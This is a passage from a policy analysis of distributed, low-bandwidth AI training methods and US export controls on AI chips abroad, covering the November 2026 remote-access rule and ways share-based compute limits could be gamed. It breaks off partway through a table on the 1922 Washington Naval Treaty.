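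A 1.1% higher loss matters because late in training it takes a lot of compute to reduce the loss by 1%. Epoch AI calculates from the same study that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute. If the trend continued, a run on 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a run on one. This estimate extrapolates far beyond eight sites and is based on small models, so it could easily be too high or too low.

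More sites make the result worse because the changes from different sites point in almost unrelated directions, as Douillard, Rush and colleagues found. When M such changes are averaged, they partly cancel out, and the average is only about 1 ÷ √M as long as a typical change. With 16 sites it is about a quarter as long, so the shared model moves too little. The researchers partly solved this by averaging the lengths and the directions separately. In a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 learners, this raised the average image score from 28.2 to 33.6, still below the 37.6 with eight learners.

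Waiting longer between exchanges also makes the trained model worse. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the copies drift further apart, so the average of their changes looks less like the update that closely synchronised training would have made. In the 2023 experiments, perplexity was 2.9% higher with an exchange every 1,000 steps than with one every 50. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so that model's loss rose by about 1%, close to the increase from using eight sites to train a much larger model.

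A cautious developer could choose a small H. At H = 30, the value in the scaling study, the 16-trillion-parameter example would need just under 1 terabit per second, about 2% of what one fibre pair carries on Meta's network. The developer would have little reason to accept the losses from very rare exchanges unless its connections were much worse than those between commercial data centres.

### Poor links and mismatched chips

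Telecoms companies build long-distance fibre links to deliver data without errors 99.999% of the time, but training may need much less reliability. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated DiLoCo over 1,000 km of fibre and found that 5 bits per number were enough, and that sites could miss 2% of the exchanges with little harm to training. Sending 5 bits instead of 16 tripled the number of updates a link could carry. Relaxing the reliability standard added only another 6%.

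At Reddy's rate of 5 bits per number, a single wavelength of light in one fibre would carry all 16 trillion numbers in the example in about 100 seconds, and a fibre can carry many wavelengths at once. But Reddy measured the need for 5 bits on a model with just 22,000 parameters. In a single run, a 70-million-parameter language model tolerated as little as 1 bit per number early in training, though the small model failed at 1 bit once fully trained. Reddy says the precision a language model needs late in training has not yet been measured.

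Studies disagree on whether updates can be sent at less than 4-bit precision. In Douillard, Rush and colleagues' tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, 4-bit updates raised the loss by 0.09% and 2-bit updates by 32%. But Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) got good results with 1-bit updates in *GeoMesh*. Their method sends only whether each parameter should go up or down, plus the average size of the change for each block of parameters, and it uses a different inner optimiser. Those differences may explain the good results, or the results may not carry over to larger models, so 4 bits is the safer assumption.

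GeoMesh is more informative about mismatched chips and slow links. It measured the bandwidth between cloud regions in South Africa, Brazil and Europe, which was under 1 gigabit per second, and gave four different GPUs that same bandwidth. With ordinary DiLoCo and an exchange every 50 steps, the GPUs spent 66% of their time waiting for the network, and the fastest one spent another 21% waiting for the slower ones. GeoMesh's method gives faster GPUs more steps in each round and compresses the updates about 32-fold. This cut the training time for a 150-million-parameter model from 12 hours to 2.8, while perplexity rose from 23.0 to 23.4.

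All four GPUs were in the same data centre, and the simulated network had no delays or lost data. The experiment is still a warning that DiLoCo alone doesn't make a slow connection good enough. A developer also needs compression and some way to balance the work.

### Training over the ordinary internet

Several groups want to train models on computers that belong to many different people, but home internet connections make this hard. Epoch AI calculates that at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, training DeepSeek-V3 with basic data parallelism would take 5,000 years.

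The largest model of this kind is probably Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a training run that anyone could join or leave over ordinary internet links, while an automatic system checked the contributions. Participants sent only the largest changes to the model and saved the rest for later rounds. The developers found the model broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in single data centres. If they used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, the run took around 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/800 of the estimate for Grok 4.

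DiLoCo requires every site to hold a complete copy of the model, which rules out most home computers. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) avoided this requirement with pipeline parallelism, dividing an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages and giving each participant only one. The data passing between stages would normally overwhelm a home connection, so they compressed it about 100-fold. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, most using consumer GPUs, trained the model on 500 billion tokens. Computers joined the run 669 times and left it 607 times.

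The system achieved 63% of the efficiency of H100s in a data centre, and the final model was nearly as good as one trained centrally. This is impressive engineering, but the run used only about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 1/19,000 of what Grok 4 used. About 20 H100s could have done the same work in the same time.

In *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026), Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues combined the two approaches. Some data centres each held a whole copy of the model, while groups of small participants each split a copy among themselves. With a 512-million-parameter model, this raised the loss by 3.3%, compared with 3.8% when every copy was split up and compressed. Both penalties are larger than those for DiLoCo between well-equipped sites, so small participants are a relatively inefficient source of compute.

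### Could such a network reach the frontier?

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably technically feasible, but that projects that train this way are unlikely to gather enough compute this decade.

Its technical argument starts from INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained with about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The participants trained for 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates. They saved bandwidth in only two ways, by exchanging updates every 100 steps and by sending them as 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression would allow about 64 times as much compute, and that exchanging data in the background would allow another fourfold increase.

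Together those improvements would allow a training run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a thirtieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The remaining increase would have to come from better connections or from methods that nobody has yet combined at scale. Epoch AI's optimism on this point is reasonable but somewhat speculative.

Gathering the chips looks harder. At the end of 2025, the largest internet runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs, and the largest active network was about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. Epoch AI considers two precedents for how large a network could become:

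- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak.
- Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment. Its machines cannot train AI models, but the same money would buy a data centre capable of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The Bitcoin comparison suggests that a network could get very large if it paid its participants well. But it would then compete for chips with companies that can use them more efficiently, which is the main reason to doubt this would happen.

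The compute used in internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around mid-2031. The 2026 runs don't seem to have kept up that growth. Agora used less compute than INTELLECT-1, and the rough estimate for Covenant-72B is about the same as the top of the range Epoch AI had reported for 2025.

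### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Reinforcement learning divides naturally into two jobs. Many sites, each with its own copy of the model, can generate and score answers. A much smaller group of chips then uses the scored answers to update the parameters, and occasionally sends the sites a new version of the model.

The sites that generate answers never need to communicate with each other. They send back text, and a 10,000-token answer is only about 40 kilobytes. The new parameters are the only large transfer, and they can arrive late. Epoch AI explains that developers often let sites generate answers with a version of the model that is two to five updates old.

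INTELLECT-2, another Prime Intellect project, used more than 800 computers to generate answers for training a model with 32 billion parameters. The sites generating answers used four times as much compute as those updating the model, partly because the developers threw away groups of answers that were all equally good or bad, since the model could learn nothing from them. If a frontier developer had the same ratio, four fifths of its compute for reinforcement learning could be at scattered sites.

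Larger models make this harder too, because they take longer to send. At 16 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes about nine minutes to send over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. The 16-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would take 43 minutes even at 100 gigabits per second. Commercial data centres could manage that, but home computers have much slower connections and couldn't hold the model.

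As reinforcement learning takes up more of the training process, a limit on large clusters abroad restricts less of that process. A data centre that a government allowed for serving users could generate answers for training instead, with the same chips and much the same software. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* similarly argues that governments can currently watch for large sites and new fibre links, but might no longer see them. It also quotes Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, who warned in 2025 that people understood reinforcement learning less well than earlier training methods.

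### Who gains

Infrequent updates mainly help a company that already owns several large sites. The company in the earlier example, with 3 million H100-equivalents, could have had 210,000 of them in one middle-group country and 750,000 across four. If the penalty for extra sites follows Epoch AI's trend, splitting a run four ways would waste about a quarter of the compute. That would leave the equivalent of 570,000 on one site, which is still 2.7 times what the company could have used in one country. The four countries wouldn't need to be neighbours or be linked by the company's own fibre, so the sites could be in Brazil, Poland, India and Malaysia.

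A crowd of small participants gains much less. To match Grok 4 in 100 days, a network with Agora's mix of computers would need about 2.5 million contributors. A network using DiLoCo would need larger participants, because each has to hold the whole model plus two optimiser values per parameter. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, that alone would fill the memory of 1,200 H100s, so each participant would have to be a substantial company.

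Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who also studies how governments could regulate compute, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough compute for frontier training, even if they combine all their sites. Governments could therefore track them through their chip purchases. This argument remains strong, because low-communication training doesn't reduce the number of chips a run needs. Transformer also argued that a developer would have to lay huge amounts of visible new fibre. That argument is weaker now, because the example above needs about 1 terabit per second, which existing cables can easily carry.

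Mid-sized owners have tens of thousands of chips each. Three middle-group countries that pooled their default quotas would have had 150,000 H100s, roughly enough to repeat Grok 4's run in 120 days after allowing for the penalty. The links between them would be affordable, but the countries would have to agree to reserve the chips for the run for four months, trust each other with copies of the model, and decide who owned the result.

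## How do US rules now decide who may use chips abroad?

US rules now depend mainly on who the customer is. Since 19 November 2026, supplying chips to a data centre abroad has required a US licence if the centre gives companies from China, or another country under a US arms embargo, more computing power than about 760 H100s. American companies can put as many chips as they like in most other countries. The regulations no longer contain the AI Diffusion Rule's share limits, which would have capped what American companies could build abroad.

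The Trump administration published this rule 18 months after announcing the end of the old one. In between, it made separate deals with Gulf states, made it possible to sell older chips to China, and drafted and then dropped a worldwide licensing system based on cluster size.

### The Gulf agreements

Exporters had needed a licence to ship advanced chips to the Gulf since 2023, which gave the administration leverage there. In May 2025, days after the administration gave up on the AI Diffusion Rule, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The Emirati company G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would get the rest for their data centres in the country.

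The White House said the UAE had also promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Like the old 50% limit, this would put at least one chip in the United States for each one in Abu Dhabi, but Emirati investors would help pay for the US data centres. Saudi Arabia made a more general pledge to invest $600 billion in the United States, which it raised to almost $1 trillion in November 2025.

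The licences announced by the end of 2025 covered far fewer chips than the headlines:

| Recipient | Chips planned | Chips licensed by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| G42, in the UAE | 100,000 a year | up to 35,000 GB300s |
| American companies in the UAE | 400,000 a year | for Microsoft, the equivalent of 60,400 A100s |
| Humain, in Saudi Arabia | several hundred thousand over five years | up to 35,000 GB300s |

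Nvidia's GB300 does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of roughly 90,000 H100s. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed an approved company the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in one country by then. Microsoft's licence, which the company disclosed in November 2025, covered the equivalent of only about 19,000.

The first Gulf licences were about as large as the old ceilings, but the plans went well beyond them. If all 400,000 chips a year for American companies were GB300s, they would add a million H100-equivalents in the UAE each year. The five largest owners together had around 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so their combined 7% allowance for the UAE would have been about a million, and they would have used it up in one year.

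The US has since reached agreements with more countries. Huxiu's *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites a Financial Times report that the UAE and Qatar have signed agreements under Pax Silica, an American initiative to protect AI technology and its supply chain. Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, South Korea and India have also signed. A country's access to chips now depends partly on what it has negotiated, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule would have given every middle-group country the same quota.

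### Selling older chips to China

On 15 January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on selling certain chips to China. It had normally refused licences for them, but said it would now consider applications case by case if a chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as an H100 but more memory, qualifies. So does AMD's MI325X, which is just under both limits. GB200s and GB300s are much too powerful to qualify.

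According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule capped total shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 800,000 H200s to American customers, for example, it could have sent up to 400,000 to China. The rule also required an independent laboratory in the United States to test samples from each batch, and the buyer to have procedures to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

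This limit is also a share, but of one product's US sales, which are a poor measure of how much compute a country ends up with. Fewer than half of the 400,000 H200s in the example could repeat the Grok 4 training run in 90 days. By comparison, Poland's default quota under the AI Diffusion Rule was 50,000 H100s for three years. The ceiling does ensure that American customers get more of each chip than Chinese customers do, and it stops a manufacturer from diverting most of its production to China when chips are scarce.

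The new policy did not lead to quick sales. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that the US government had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers. Nvidia had earned nothing from them yet and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

### The draft that BIS dropped

In March 2026, Reuters reported on a draft rule that would have brought back worldwide licensing, with conditions that depended on how many chips a buyer wanted to install. Orders of up to about 1,000 GB300s would have had a fairly simple review. For orders of 200,000 or more (roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents), the host country might have had to give security guarantees and invest in American AI, as in the US bargain with the UAE.

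The Commerce Department withdrew the draft later that month. A system like this would have restricted German and Chinese companies with clusters of the same size in much the same way, at least until the review began. It would probably also have provoked many of the complaints that had ended the AI Diffusion Rule, since allies would again have needed American permission to build. The rule BIS published in November also has a compute threshold, but it counts only compute that goes to customers from embargoed countries.

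### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

US export controls cover the movement of goods, software and technology. BIS advised in 2009 that they did not cover supplying computing power over a network, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley Rein, 2026). Chinese companies that could not import H100 chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia, and several rented large numbers.

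In mid-2026 the US government issued guidance on buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, and China criticised it. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reports that lawyers saw it as more a clarification than a new restriction, because the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies already could not buy advanced chips freely. There were no controls on renting chips, but the controls on purchases already depended on where a company's parent was based.

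### How the November 2026 rule works

BIS closed this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule restricts the supply of chips and does not make renting an export. A supplier needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to move them between or within foreign countries, if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to certain customers. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China, including Hong Kong, is by far the most important of these countries for AI.

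The condition stays with the chips after the sale. If a data centre bought 5,000 H100s for local customers and a year later rented 1,000 of them to a company from Shanghai, its owner or operator would need a licence at that point. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. It also applies to American chips inside foreign-made servers, even if they make up only a small part of the server's value.

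In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot escape the rule by not asking. BIS expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to find out who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

The rule seems to leave one gap. It applies to exports and to transfers in foreign countries, so its licence requirement does not, on its face, stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Texas that have never left the United States. The American provider would still be fully under US jurisdiction, and the government could regulate it in other ways.

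BIS says it will decide on applications case by case. It has not banned large-scale renting by Chinese companies outright, so the effect will depend a lot on how many licences it grants.

The rule mostly uses "SI" instead of "AI" because an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, directed agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". An "SI semiconductor" is an advanced AI chip, regardless of how capable the models running on it are.

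### What fits under 12 million TPP

At about 15,800 TPP per H100, the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

or roughly four racks of Nvidia's GB200s, with 72 chips in each. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, 760 H100s can do about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is half a percent of the estimate for Grok 4. Even in a full year, they would do just under the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.

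The threshold is therefore far below what a frontier run needs, and it is low even for ordinary commercial work. MiniMax, a fairly small Chinese developer, could have rented at least seven times that many chips for a year with its research budget. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let any middle-group buyer import more than twice the threshold every year without a licence.

The rule also covers inference. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from running advanced models on this compute as well as training them. A Chinese company that serves a chatbot to users in Indonesia from a data centre in Malaysia could easily need 760 H100s, and its supplier would then need a licence. This is stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule's ban on frontier training, which left approved companies free to run any model for customers. It also removes the need, which that ban created, to work out whether a given chip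 is being used for training or inference.

BIS's explanation is less clear about whether compute supplied to different companies is added together. It refers in one place to compute supplied to "companies" from the embargoed countries, and in another to "an entity". Two Chinese start-ups with 400 H100s each in the same building would exceed the threshold together but not separately. Morrison Foerster describes the 12 million threshold as an aggregate, which suggests that the start-ups' compute would be combined. An operator would be safer assuming so.

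### Linked data centres

BIS counts linked data centres as one to stop companies from avoiding the threshold by using more sites. Morrison Foerster describes linked sites as those that operate as one by using a network, which may be purely digital, to pool resources, distribute work and copy data.

Two hypothetical data centres in Malaysia each rent 750 H100s to the same Chinese company. That is 11.85 million TPP at each site, just below the threshold.

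| Connection between the two sites | Compute that counts | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the customer does separate work at each | 11.85 million TPP at each | No |
| One operator moves jobs and copies data between them | 23.7 million TPP together | Yes |
| Two operators, but the customer trains one model across both | Unclear | Unclear |

In the last case, the customer has connected the sites with its own software, without a link built by either operator. The software perhaps exchanges updates every few minutes over an ordinary internet connection, as in the DiLoCo method. One could reasonably argue that the sites form a unified whole, because the two copies of the model work towards a single result. But each operator sees only a customer with 750 chips who sends and receives a moderate amount of data, and may not know that the other site exists.

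Morrison Foerster joins the three features with "and", while Huxiu's paraphrase of the same test uses "or". If a link requires all three, sites that only exchange model updates may not be linked, because no operator is balancing work between them. If any one is enough, two data centres that back up each other's files might be linked even though nobody could train a model across them. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and how sites are added up as issues companies should raise with BIS.

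This uncertainty matters much more for mid-sized models than for frontier training. Repeating the Grok 4 run in 90 days would take about 161,000 H100s, or 215 unlinked sites of 750 each. Adding sites lowers training quality, so the developer would need more compute to make up for it. Epoch AI's trend for this penalty implies that the compute needed grows roughly with the fifth root of the number of sites, which raises the total to almost 800 sites. Somebody would have to find hundreds of operators willing to rent to a Chinese company without any of them, or BIS, noticing the pattern. The linking test could therefore miss many linked sites and still block this route at the frontier. A mid-sized run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take only about six such sites, including the penalty.

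The test is probably hardest on big cloud companies, because they network their data centres so that work and data can move between them, which is close to the definition of linked. If a company has 50 linked data centres abroad, and all its customers from embargoed countries count together, it reaches the threshold by renting them an average of 15 H100s at each site. A small company with two isolated buildings could rent them 750 in each. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with many sites consider keeping the compute for these customers separate from the rest.

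None of this restricts how an American or European company links its own sites. An American developer could now build in Poland, Czechia, Austria and Hungary and train one model across all four without asking BIS, as long as no customers from embargoed countries were involved. The separate ban on training frontier models outside the favoured group has also ended, because BIS had attached it to approvals and exceptions under the AI Diffusion Rule.

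### Licences for five more countries

The rule keeps one test based on location. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. Huxiu reports that BIS will consider each country's export controls and its cooperation with the United States. The requirement does not apply when the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, provided that the shipments are reported. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are monthly.

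BIS also restored the licence requirements that it had before 2025 for other groups of countries, including the Gulf states. The combined effect depends on the buyer, the place and the customer:

| Hypothetical purchase | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| An American company puts 300,000 H100s in Malaysia for American and Malaysian customers | No, but the shipments must appear in monthly reports |
| A Malaysian company puts 5,000 in Malaysia for local customers | Yes |
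| A Japanese company puts 100,000 in Malaysia and rents them to a French start-up | Yes |
| A German company puts 300,000 in Poland for its own use | No |
| A German company puts 1,000 in Poland and rents them to a company from Beijing | Yes |
| An American company puts 5,000 in the UAE | Yes |

The first two cases show how much policy has changed. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the American company would have needed about 4.3 million H100-equivalents worldwide to put 300,000 in Malaysia. Now its size doesn't matter, while a local competitor needs permission for a much smaller cluster. The exception makes sense if BIS trusts American companies to watch their customers more closely. It also gives American companies a commercial advantage in five countries, regardless of how well each one guards its chips.

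The exception for American companies covers only the licence requirement for those countries. An American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a licence to give Chinese customers more than 12 million TPP.

BIS can add countries to the list. It has also threatened import restrictions, a lower status under US export controls and other penalties for governments that tolerate evasion. Because of these threats, the AI Diffusion Rule's ranking of countries seems to survive in part despite the rule's formal repeal, though far fewer countries are now affected.

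The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies design themselves. Factories that make or package advanced chips must presume that the chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS has removed some of the ways to show otherwise when the designer is in a country subject to the licence requirement. Without this change, a company that could no longer rent Nvidia's chips might have found it easier to have its own made abroad.

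### Recommender systems and the 90-day deadline

The licence requirement for remote access does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media app plays next. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters commercially because some of the largest Chinese customers for compute abroad run shopping and video apps. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the customer must use the compute only for recommendations, and reporting requirements apply.

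Companies train recommender systems on the same kinds of chips as language models. A customer with 5,000 H100s could run recommendations during the day and train a chatbot at night, which would end its exemption but might be hard for the operator to notice. The exemption is the weakest part of the rule for security. Without it, though, BIS would have had to handle licences for a lot of compute it does not consider dangerous.

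Data centres that already provided more than 12 million TPP to the restricted customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", which could be worse than a fine for a company that needs new chips every year. Huxiu gives the maximum civil penalty as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, and criminal cases can bring up to 20 years in prison.

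### First reactions

Supporters say the rule ends an obvious inconsistency. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar said that China had been using such loopholes for years and that the rule would help protect America's lead in AI. BIS calls the new control a logical extension of the old ones. The consistency argument is strong, because a developer can train the same model on a rented H100 as on one it owns, so a ban on buying does little if renting is easy. However, a rented chip is easier to cut off, and the old position left American companies some control over the compute.

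Morrison Foerster says BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that served Chinese customers remotely. Operators had relied on the 2009 advice, and some will now worry that BIS could treat those projects as violations.

BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and officials can still revise the text.

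China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but did not specify them. Huxiu expects Chinese developers to face higher costs and slower progress if the United States enforces the rule strictly. That seems likely for companies that rent many of their chips abroad, but the size of the effect depends on licences that BIS has yet to decide on and on how many chips the companies can get in China.

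Data centre owners in Southeast Asia may have to choose between American chips and Chinese customers, and their lenders are also at risk. According to Huxiu, Bloomberg counted about $49 billion of loans to Asia-Pacific data centre companies since 2023. Many are secured on rental contracts or on the chips themselves. Some lenders anticipated this risk. One draft agreement, for a $300 million loan to buy chips for a data centre in Thailand that would serve Tencent, requires full early repayment if the United States puts Tencent on a restricted list.

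The governments of the five countries have mostly been cautious. Singapore, which had already joined Pax Silica, is asking the United States about "trusted access" for its companies. Its ministries said they "do not condone" using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). Indonesia promised to enforce the US controls, and Thailand's foreign minister said Thailand and the United States would have to talk.

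Malaysia has the most at stake, because it has approved about $95 billion of data centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister told Reuters that the government was considering a law to make data centres disclose who operates them, where they are and which GPUs they import. The law is meant to keep restricted chips in Malaysia. It would help against smuggling, but a company in Shanghai can rent a chip over the internet without the chip leaving Malaysia, so BIS will probably also want Malaysia to collect customers' names.

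## How can a limit on compute abroad be gamed?

A company can get round a limit on compute abroad by using chips that the limit doesn't count, by having somebody else own the chips, or, if the limit is a share of the company's total compute, by adding chips at home. Adding chips at home is often what the government wanted. Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule's share limits, so the evidence for most of those limits' weaknesses comes from the rule's wording. In the documented cases, which are cruder, Chinese developers rented chips in Southeast Asia while renting was still legal, and smugglers lied about where chips were going.

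### Adding chips at home

Suppose an American cloud company owns 1 million H100-equivalents and has 100,000 of them in Malaysia. That is 10% of its compute, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed 7%. The company could have complied in several ways:

| Response | In Malaysia | Total | Share in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| Move 30,000 chips to Texas | 70,000 | 1,000,000 | 7% |
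| Sell 32,300 of the Malaysian chips | 67,700 | 967,700 | 7% |
| Add 428,600 chips in Texas | 100,000 | 1,428,600 | 7% |

The last option would cost around $10 billion, based on Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, which costs about $24,000 per H100-equivalent including the building. Nobody would spend that just to keep 30,000 chips in Malaysia, but a company that is expanding anyway gets the same result at no extra cost. If its compute grows 2.5-fold a year and it adds none in Malaysia, Malaysia's share of its compute falls to 7% in under five months.

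BIS wanted companies to grow at home as they grew abroad, so this isn't evasion, but it means the limit doesn't restrict the Malaysian cluster. A government that objects to the cluster itself needs a site threshold or a fixed quota instead.

Keeping chips at home becomes evasion when the main purpose is to have them counted. AGORA's archived text, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), applied the share limits to all the advanced chips a company "owned" and did not require them to be switched on. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has a TPP of about 5,000, just above the 4,800 at which a chip counted as advanced. A company replacing its A100s could have left the old ones unplugged in their racks, and every 100,000 of them would have raised its allowance in each middle-group country by about 2,200 H100-equivalents. New chips waiting in a Texas warehouse for a power connection would also have counted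 in full.

BIS could have closed this gap by counting only chips that were installed and running. But it would then have had to check how much a company used its chips, which is much harder than checking how many it bought.

### Which chips count

Any threshold gives chip designers a reason to make a chip that falls just below it. In October 2022 the United States restricted chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, whose slower connections kept them outside the restriction, until BIS changed the test a year later.

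The AI Diffusion Rule did not count a lower tier of weaker chips towards its share limits. Exporters needed a licence to send these chips to some countries, but BIS would normally have granted it unless the buyer was from an embargoed country. A chip with a TPP of 4,700 and a low enough density would have been in this tier. About 3.4 of these chips can do as much arithmetic as one H100, so 168,000 of them would have matched a country's quota without using any of it. They would have needed more power, space and networking than the equivalent H100s, so this would have been expensive but plausible.

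Chinese chips were another gap. Only validated end users had to avoid them, and the quotas counted only chips that BIS had licensed, so a country could have filled its quota with Nvidia chips and then bought more chips from Huawei. Few Chinese chips were available for export in 2025, so this gap would have mattered more later.

Small orders allowed under the exemption could also have added up. Thirty separate buyers, each importing the maximum of about 1,700 H100s, could together have imported slightly more than a full three-year country quota every year. The exemption was meant to allow this for buyers such as thirty universities, but it would have been evasion if one developer was behind them all. BIS counted companies under one parent as one buyer and made each buyer certify its purchases. The seller also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. These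 measures would have created records, but they depended on buyers being honest about who owned them.

### Whose chips count

The share limits applied to each owner, but a developer can rent from several. If three cloud companies each owned 1 million H100-equivalents, each could have put 70,000 in Malaysia. One developer could have rented all 210,000, enough to use more compute in 90 days than Grok 4's training run did. Only the rule's separate ban on frontier training would have prohibited this.

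Joint ventures raise a harder problem. The paragraph that set the share limits counted the chips of a company and "all its subsidiary and parent entities", but did not say how large a stake makes another company a subsidiary. Suppose an American cloud company owns 49% of a Malaysian venture with 300,000 chips. The answer depends on the counting method:

| Method | Chips that count | Total the company would need at 7% |
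|---|---|---|
| Count only ventures it controls | 0 | none |
| Count in proportion to its stake | 147,000 | 2.1 million |
| Count all chips in any venture it part-owns | 300,000 | 4.3 million |

If only controlled ventures count, companies also have an incentive to hold minority stakes abroad and majority stakes at home. A 51% stake in an American venture with 500,000 chips would add all 500,000 to the company's total and let it put 35,000 more in Malaysia. Counting chips in proportion to ownership would remove most of the benefit, but officials would then need to know each owner's share of every venture.

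A company might also sell its Malaysian chips to an investment fund and rent them back. The rule handled this fairly well, because the fund would have become the owner. If it owned nothing else, 100% of its compute would have been in Malaysia, so it could not have met the 7% limit. The fund could still have applied for national approval, with a fixed ceiling that would have reached 320,000 H100s in 2027, and several unrelated funds could each have had their own ceiling. BIS could have refused to approve them, so the outcome would have depended more on its judgement than on the rule's numbers.

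Rules based on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters cover a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company, but they don't clearly cover a start-up with Chinese founders and investors that has its head office in Singapore and no parent company. Companies also move their headquarters for ordinary commercial reasons, so a move alone doesn't show that a company is trying to avoid the rules.

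The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires foreign companies on its Entity List to get a licence to buy many American goods. In September 2025 it extended the list's restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones. BIS (2025) then suspended the extension for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless it prolongs the pause. Even when this ownership test applies, it doesn't cover a company in which listed companies hold 49%.

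### When the count happens

BIS would have checked the 50% limit only on 1 February and 1 August. An American company with exactly half of its million chips in the United States could therefore have added 200,000 in Norway on 2 February, reducing its American share to 42%, and waited until August to add 200,000 at home. Six months is long enough for two 90-day training runs. An average over the whole period would be harder to game than a count on two known dates.

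The 7% limit had no measurement date, which created the opposite problem. If a company with a million chips, 70,000 of them in Malaysia, had scrapped 200,000 old ones in Texas, its Malaysian share would have risen from 7% to 8.75% without the company moving any chips. The rule was about transferring and installing chips, so it is unclear whether this would have broken it.

BIS counted chips against a country's quota when it licensed them, so a company could have used up the quota with licences for chips it had not yet received, and shut out its rivals. BIS limited this by requiring a purchase order with each application. But the order could be conditional on getting the licence, so a company would have risked little by applying early.

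### The Washington Naval Treaty

Governments have tried before to limit each country's share of military power. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers).

| Country | Capital ships, tons | Share of the American total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
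| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

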